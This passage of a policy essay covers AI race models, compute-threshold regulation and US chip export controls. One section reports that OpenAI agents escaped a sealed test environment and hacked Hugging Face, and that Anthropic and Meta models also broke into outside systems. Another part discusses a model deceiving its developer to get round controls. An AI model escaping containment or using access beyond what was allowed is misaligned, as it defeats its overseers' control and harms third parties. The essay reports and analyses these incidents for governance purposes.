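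But further safety work has made flying very safe. Once aeroplanes were good enough for general use, passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly. The same happens in the model if capability has a ceiling. If the lab can't go beyond 3, 12 units of safety work bring survival back up to 78%, and 30 units bring it to 90%. The essay contrasts flying with American stock-car racing, where going slightly faster can win the race and drivers seem to offset much of the benefit of safer cars.

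At the moment, AI companies probably tend to respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, since a more capable model is worth a great deal to them. The essay's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF makes models more reliable, so it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The essay leaves open whether this effect is large or small for AI.

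Competition can make things worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, one of which starts ahead, racing to be the first to use a powerful technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it has. A state can use the technology without danger once it fully understands it. A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. Winning the race gives a payoff of 0, and losing gives −e, where e is what Stafford and colleagues call *enmity*.

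In one of their illustrations enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster per use, and a state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period. The states change their behaviour when the risk of the most powerful version passes about 17%, and again at about 20%. Those settings imply the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
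|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version | About 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version they have | About 17% |
| 6% | Both use the most powerful version they have | About 6% |

Research that cut the risk per use from 22% to 16% would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. Even cutting it to 6% would leave the world slightly worse off than before the research. Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues count only the safest one.

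Higher enmity always makes the race at least as dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals may already be using their most powerful version, so they have no further risk to take, and a safer version means fewer disasters. Modeling Cooperation, a project that built a web tool for exploring a related model, similarly argues that somewhat cautious companies can speed up in response to a safety breakthrough, while those already running as fast as they can cannot.

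A complete reversal is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation considers the one in its tool's model "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The reversal in Stafford and colleagues' model arises partly because states have only three options, so a small change in risk can move a state straight from waiting to recklessness. Real developers can adjust their behavior in smaller steps, so they seem more likely to offset part of a safety gain than to turn it into a loss.

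### Should rivals know where they stand?

Many upstream tools produce information. Competitors can also use some of it, such as a chip's proof of how much compute its owner used or a public database of AI progress, to see how they compare with each other.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, concluded that such information tends to be dangerous. In their model each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if another team does, and nothing if there is a disaster. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

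| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters less (μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners is worth the risk. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's can depend on how much capability matters to winning. When teams know only their own, weak teams take the risks, and a reckless team wins only if every other team is weak too. When teams know everyone's, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind. As capability comes to matter more, close races remain fairly common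 but it becomes rare for all the teams to be weak, so knowing everyone's capability can become the more dangerous case.

These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The *decisiveness* of the race, m, is how much a small lead matters. If two states are level and one gives up ten points of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when m is 1, and to about 65% when m is 6. In a less decisive race, even states that know they are level gain little from giving up safety. Public information also lets states discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less.

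In the main illustration, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The exact crossing point doesn't mean much. With no luck, the two cases are almost equally dangerous under the same settings, at just under 50%. The more useful conclusion is that openness does more good while nobody is sure how to build the technology, and may become harmful once the remaining steps are clear.

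Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had forty missiles and the Soviet Union had four. With Sputnik, the first satellite, openness instead added to the hurry. The public launch in 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they rushed to launch their own satellite within four months. These cases illustrate the logic, but each had many other causes.

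In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading AI labs regularly published their capability results while investing heavily in safety, which the earlier model would not predict. They also asked readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

### People in a race

The models assume that competitors calculate their best move. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which examines what people do. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

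Each participant ran an imaginary technology company and raced one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

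| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round | Average earnings if both players always chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | About 61 units |
| 60% | 55.8% | About 27 units |
| 90% | 56.4% | About 7 units |

Two players who always chose Safe would have earned about 59 units each on average. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would have earned almost nothing, yet people in that group still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

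Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked gambling would choose Unsafe at different rates from people who didn't. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the early participants behaved.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. Players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing it themselves, which fits the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others to begin with. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance.

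The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

The experiment can't show that competition caused the recklessness, because it had no comparison group of people developing the technology without a competitor. The setback also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas the catastrophes that worry AI safety funders would hurt everybody. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own £2, or less careful, since they would bear only a small part of the harm.

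### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Most of these models can show whether an effect is good or bad but not how large it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race between AI labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

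In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limited all of them to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Two forces explain the difference. A lab that speeds up takes the prize from its competitors, and with three labs it counts only a third of the danger it adds. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if such a month, taken by everyone, would reduce the total hazard by at least

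N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is how much a lab discounts money that arrives a month later, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, impatience and ignored danger contribute 0.75% and the contest contributes 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Labs under a common rule would accept the delay for 0.25%.

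The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after labs start counting all the danger they cause. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first start counting all the danger, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. Because the two forces multiply each other, a simple sum of paths would be misleading here.

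Gan also estimates how large risk compensation might be. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same pace, but they speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%. Over a range of larger improvements, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. In this model, then, safety research reduces risk by less than it appears to, but is still well worth doing.

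Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all three. If one lab slows to the jointly best pace, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The other two labs also slow down a little, which supports backing a careful company, but this effect depends on the settings. When the prize is small compared with what else the labs stand to lose, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

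Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the jointly best pace without any rule. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some work secret, and what they publish helps foreign competitors. Revealing who is ahead, which is different from publishing findings, can also make a close race worse.

### From models to real developers

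Gan's assumptions that labs would take 18 months and run a 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, and set the strength of the contest to match. If the race is much shorter or much less dangerous, no strength of contest fits that assumption. The model's results follow from the scenario, and the figures could be very different for the real industry.

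The other models have similar gaps. Whether more expensive compute helps depends on θ, whether safety research helps depends on how hostile the competitors are, and whether openness helps depends on the role of luck. No one has good measurements of these for AI companies, and they may change from year to year. The models also differ on basics such as how competitors respond when a careful developer gives up speed or gains an advantage.

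Real developers also face pressures that most of the models omit. After an accident, they can lose customers, employees or lawsuits. Governments can regulate them, and developers can negotiate with each other. Most of this should make them more careful than the models suggest. But they may underestimate the danger, and investors may push them to move faster.

Release decisions would provide more direct evidence of risk compensation. If a company held back a model as too dangerous and then released it because of a new safeguard, the safeguard would have increased the use of a dangerous system, whether or not it reduced the total risk. But outsiders seldom learn which models a company would have held back without the safeguard.

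## Has tracking computing power given governments a hold on AI?

Outsiders, often including governments, seldom know what a frontier AI company has built until the company announces it. Advocates of *compute governance*, or governing AI through the chips it runs on, think they can get around this problem. A company can keep a training run secret, but it still has to rent or build a data centre full of chips to carry it out.

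### Why compute?

Sastry and colleagues list four advantages of chips over data and code: compute is *detectable*, *excludable* (suppliers can withhold it) and *quantifiable*, and its supply is concentrated in a few companies. Because compute is quantifiable, lawmakers can write a number of operations into a rule.

The idea is that a developer tells the government about a large training run, so officials know who is building the most capable models and roughly when they will be ready. Officials can then ask for tests, demand safeguards or stop the run. Sastry and colleagues list four ways for governments to learn this: estimates from public information, reports by developers and cloud companies, an international register of AI chips, and monitoring of data centres that doesn't expose customers' data. Existing laws rely almost entirely on reports by developers.

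The 19 authors, five of them then at OpenAI, disagreed about which of their proposals would be desirable. They warn that whether a policy does good or harm could depend on small details of its design. Reports can leak trade secrets, monitoring can invade people's privacy, and an agency that decides who may train large models could abuse that power. They would therefore leave small-scale computing alone, use compute controls only for dangers that governments have to prevent in advance, and review the controls regularly.

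### How a threshold works

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and a *token* is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one. To process a token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. During training it then does about twice as much arithmetic again to work out how to adjust the parameters. That makes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

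training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the line of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and below the line of 10²⁶ that an American executive order used and California still uses. Two other invented models show how far apart the lines are:

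| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

In many current models only some of the parameters work on each token, and then only those count in the formula.

The calculation also shows why large training runs are hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 chips about 104 days.

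Developers choose the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so they can do this calculation in advance, and the EU relies on that. Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, after a model crosses the threshold or after the developer learns that it will. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* that the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large run begins. A government could therefore learn about a model months before anyone can use it.

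But a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing such models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, enough to go from the European threshold to the Californian one. The Commission can change its threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so.

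### Washington, Brussels and Sacramento

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first of these rules. It required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any reports companies filed before then stayed confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything from them.

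*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order at least showed such reporting was practical to administer. That seems generous, since the paper also acknowledges that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate or complete when a company had a reason to mislead. The order's fate is clearer evidence of how easily such a rule can be reversed. Advocates had secured the rule they wanted in the country that mattered most, and the next president revoked it on his own authority.

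The EU's AI Act is a statute and therefore harder to undo. Developers of models above the Act's computing-power threshold have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market, and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But even a statute can give way under pressure. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 at the earliest (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into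 compliance.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. If they assess the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, they have to send the office summaries, by default every three months, according to the office.

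Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made the internal summaries confidential. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. But a change of government in Washington can threaten state laws too. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a federal Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

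### Getting round the line

All these rules depend on developers reporting their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the United States nor the EU has an independent technical way to check the figures. Cloud companies do already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing, and software that examines signs such as power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. However, that result came from cooperative data centres, and researchers haven't systematically tested what happens when somebody disguises the work. A customer can also split a job between several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. Advocates hope that checks built into the chips will eventually help.

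Even honestly reported compute figures become a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, developers could match the 400-billion-parameter model after two years with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more ordinary models cross the threshold. No single threshold can fix both problems, because raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt those ordinary models but also let through more of the efficient and possibly dangerous ones.

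Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. The small model picks up some of the stronger model's ability without repeating all of its training. For example, training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens uses less than a fifth of the compute at which the European duties begin. Rules can count the operations the stronger model used to produce the answers, but this is difficult to enforce when the two models belong to different companies.

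Training thresholds also don't count the compute spent when people use a model, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. Many models now give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, and companies run them in large groups. A group of 1,200 agents, each built on the 400-billion-parameter model and each processing 10 million tokens, would use about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the EU's threshold. A training threshold can flag the model behind such a group, but it can't show that somebody is running the group or what they are using it for.

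Defenders of thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training it, when nobody can yet test its abilities. The filter picks out a few models that deserve a closer look and leaves thousands of small developers alone. The AI Act partly works this way. A developer above the line can argue that its model isn't dangerous, and the European Commission can add models below the line. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

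This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger. It helps less with a small distilled model that the Commission doesn't know about. It also makes more depend on the closer look, which requires staff, access to models and clear duties. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the EU's enforcement body were working on AI safety in 2026.

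### The summer of 2026

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of these rules. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. They had escaped a sealed environment during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to state officials. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI is exactly the kind of company that the law's compute line is meant to cover, but the attack fell outside the law's definition of an incident, which does not depend on the number of computing operations.

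Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the attack might meet some of these conditions but not clearly all of them. They also point out that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether an incident qualifies, although reports are meant to get such information to the government.

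A broader law that required companies to report warning signs might have made a difference. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the public heard of the attack. Under such a law, the state could have known then, though it might not have understood the signs or had the power to intervene. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description of an incident.

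California acted quickly once the attack was public. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on new auditing laws and to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, off-switches and wider incident reporting. The attorney general opened an investigation, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that the state had sued OpenAI. Even OpenAI asked for a tougher law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But officials were responding to what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators had published, rather than to a report filed under SB 53.

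### Has a regulator acted on what it was told?

The EU comes closest to having such a hold. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, on 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before making them public. A regulator therefore briefly knew something important that the public did not, even though the Commission could not yet fine anyone for staying silent. However, the officials were still deciding whether to follow up formally after both companies had gone public, so the early notice doesn't seem to have changed much.

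Later events are better evidence that the law matters. In May the Commission still depended on goodwill. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the highest-risk class of models got additional questions. Compute is the main test for that class, so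 the threshold at least helps decide which developers have to answer more questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission was therefore using its new powers to request information the companies had not volunteered.

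The Commission has not yet acted on the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers. It has not fined either company over the incidents, although another spokesperson pointed out in September that it could recall models in extreme cases.

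The AI Act's exemption for research could stop the case, because both companies' models broke out during tests. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that they could still count as a failure to assess risk. A developer may have to notify the Commission of a large model before its training is finished, but if the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about what the model does in the laboratory. That would be a serious gap, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was more powerful than anything OpenAI had released.

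Supporters can reasonably say it is too early to judge. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. On this view, reporting can be worthwhile even if no official stops a training run. But the information has to reach someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, which could leave a warning about national security with a state agency that can do little about it.

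No regulator has yet publicly acted on something it knew only because a developer reported its compute, though some may have done so privately. Governments already knew about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the compute threshold has mostly determined which companies must give them information. Its counterfactual impact would be much clearer if a developer that officials weren't already watching reported a large training run, and they intervened before it finished.

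## What have chip export controls done for AI safety?

Export controls determine who can buy chips, by banning sales abroad or requiring a license for them, while reporting rules let a developer buy as many as it can afford. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep its best AI chips out of China.

### What the October 2022 rule covered

The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. It required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to sell China any AI chip that met two conditions. First, the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, had to be at least 4,800. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard training chip, met both conditions.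 It performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connection between chips without reducing their processing speed. It sold China such a chip, the H800, until BIS dropped the connection condition a year after issuing the rule.

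The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which build some of the most important ones, later added their own controls.

People supported the controls for different reasons, and officials gave military ones. In its announcement, BIS accused China of using the restricted chips to build weapons, plan operations and abuse human rights. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* adds that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up targeting and interpret battlefield information.

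Some AI safety advocates wanted American developers to have a big enough lead that they could slow down to work on safety. Making a powerful system safe takes time, and a developer with a competitor close behind may not take that time. If Chinese developers were two years behind, American ones could stop for a year to work on safety and still be ahead.

Others wanted to reduce the number of actors that need governing. If only a handful of companies can get enough chips to train a leading model, regulators have fewer companies to watch and a treaty needs fewer signatures. These aims can conflict with the military aim, because an official who wants the largest possible advantage over China has little reason to give up any of it by waiting.

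### Did AI safety advocates bring the controls about?

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the controls largely to two ideas. One is compute governance, which the essay defines as restricting hardware to control AI development. The other is choke points, technologies that a rival needs and can get from only a few suppliers.

The essay's best evidence concerns people and money. Open Philanthropy was a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and put up $55 million to found it in 2019. According to the Cairo Review, former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and strongly influenced Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, did work in the White House from 2021, though he left for RAND three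 months before the rule came out.

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), CSET researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn had urged the United States and its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China but keep selling it chips, except for particular harmful uses and users. The 2022 rule went further by cutting off the whole country from the best chips.

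The essay's account of where these ideas came from is less convincing. It says that Bostrom's early papers on openness in AI indirectly inspired some of them. But in the passage it quotes, Bostrom says that a small group seems more likely to pull ahead through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power, which is closer to an argument against relying on chips.

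The US government also used choke points against two Chinese telecoms companies before 2022, in moves that had little to do with AI safety. It cut ZTE off from American technology in 2018, and in May 2019 it put Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers.

AI mattered a great deal in the decision to impose the 2022 controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who says the "real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan said in a speech that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was talking about national security, and BIS's announcement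 did not mention AI escaping human control.

The essay is right that a belief about compute shaped the policy. But safety advocates usually use "compute governance" to mean more than export controls. Sastry and colleagues, writing after the controls began, describe ways to detect and limit dangerous training anywhere, including in the United States, whereas the 2022 rule placed no requirements on American AI companies. It seems likely that safety funders paid for expertise that officials used, and that this affected the timing or details of the controls. The funders probably had less effect on whether there would be controls at all, because the government had its own reasons for them and had already used the same tool.

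### From the first rule to the Nvidia affair

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | BIS changes its test for chips, which stops sales of the H800 |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its V3 and R1 models |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the AI Diffusion Framework, which would license AI chips worldwide. President Trump withdraws it in May |
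| April 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then relents in the summer |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will license sales of the H200, a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries |

The blacklist grew too. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts about 10 Chinese companies added a year from 2014 to 2018, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Some of the additions punished companies for helping Russia evade sanctions. CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, also expanded. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that such regimes tend to expand, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect.

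DeepSeek's models are good evidence that the first rule had a gap, but weaker evidence about what a rule without the gap would have done. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek relied on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit that rule. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow connection between these chips very well. R1 came close to the best American models and cost far less to use, and DeepSeek's models did more than anything else to convince people that the controls had failed.

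The H200 decision reversed earlier policy by allowing exports of the chip to China. According to Brookings, these exports could not exceed half of what American customers bought, sellers had to check that the buyers weren't military, and the government took 25% of the price. Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Brookings defended it in February 2026, arguing that AI progress had levelled off and so superintelligence was not approaching and the controls could not delay it. That premise has since proved wrong, so by the same reasoning the case for controls is now stronger.

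A Chinese developer that couldn't import Nvidia's chips could still train on rented ones in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) says the rule of 16 November 2026 closes this route, requires licences for five countries where buyers often divert chips, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had helped Chinese customers get around the chip export controls.

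If those reports are accurate, the company that the controls restricted could get the enforcer to hold back, a weakness that no technical threshold could fix. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Congress is considering bills that would give it more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and further restrict chipmaking equipment. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reports that supporters may attach them to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. One advocate for the bills sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple will pass.

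### How much have the controls delayed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek wrote in its 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the best American models because it was trained with less compute. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another leading developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

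Even China's state-run *Global Times* has reported that the gap between the best Chinese and American models may last. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter chip access and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. An industry expert told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time", though he also expected China to do as well or better at making AI cheap and widely available.

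Rhodium Group estimates how much difference future policy could make. It compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad. Strict enforcement means stopping smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdrawing the H200 licences. It would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12. The alternative is a deal in which Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, and the advantage then peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 the result also depends on how quickly China learns to make its own chips:

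| American advantage in compute, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

The compute used for frontier training is estimated to double about every six months. At that pace, doubling the American advantage would put Chinese developers roughly six more months behind. The true delay could be shorter, because a country with less compute can concentrate it on one large training run and because better algorithms get more out of each chip. It could also be longer, because developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers.

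Policy so far has been looser than the strict scenario. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to reports of widespread smuggling through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, mentions a study of hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to get Nvidia chips. These attempts may not have led to purchases, but they suggest that the chips were worth the trouble. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that developers can find other ways to improve their models, so a government that relies on chips alone will lose its leverage. It proposes adding training thresholds, limits on how people use the most capable models, and checks on who rents computing power.

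Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. That is a serious criticism for anyone who wants permanent superiority, but it matters less to a safety funder, who may need only a few years' delay, as long as somebody uses that time.

### Did the controls build up China's chip industry?

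Critics predicted from the beginning that the controls would backfire. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), published three weeks before the rule, warned that broad limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American suppliers without doing much to stop Chinese firms from innovating. *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reports that the chairman, Xu Zhijun, thinks American restrictions strengthened the Chinese chip industry. Huawei wants the restrictions lifted and would say this whether or not it were true, but there is independent evidence that the industry is growing.

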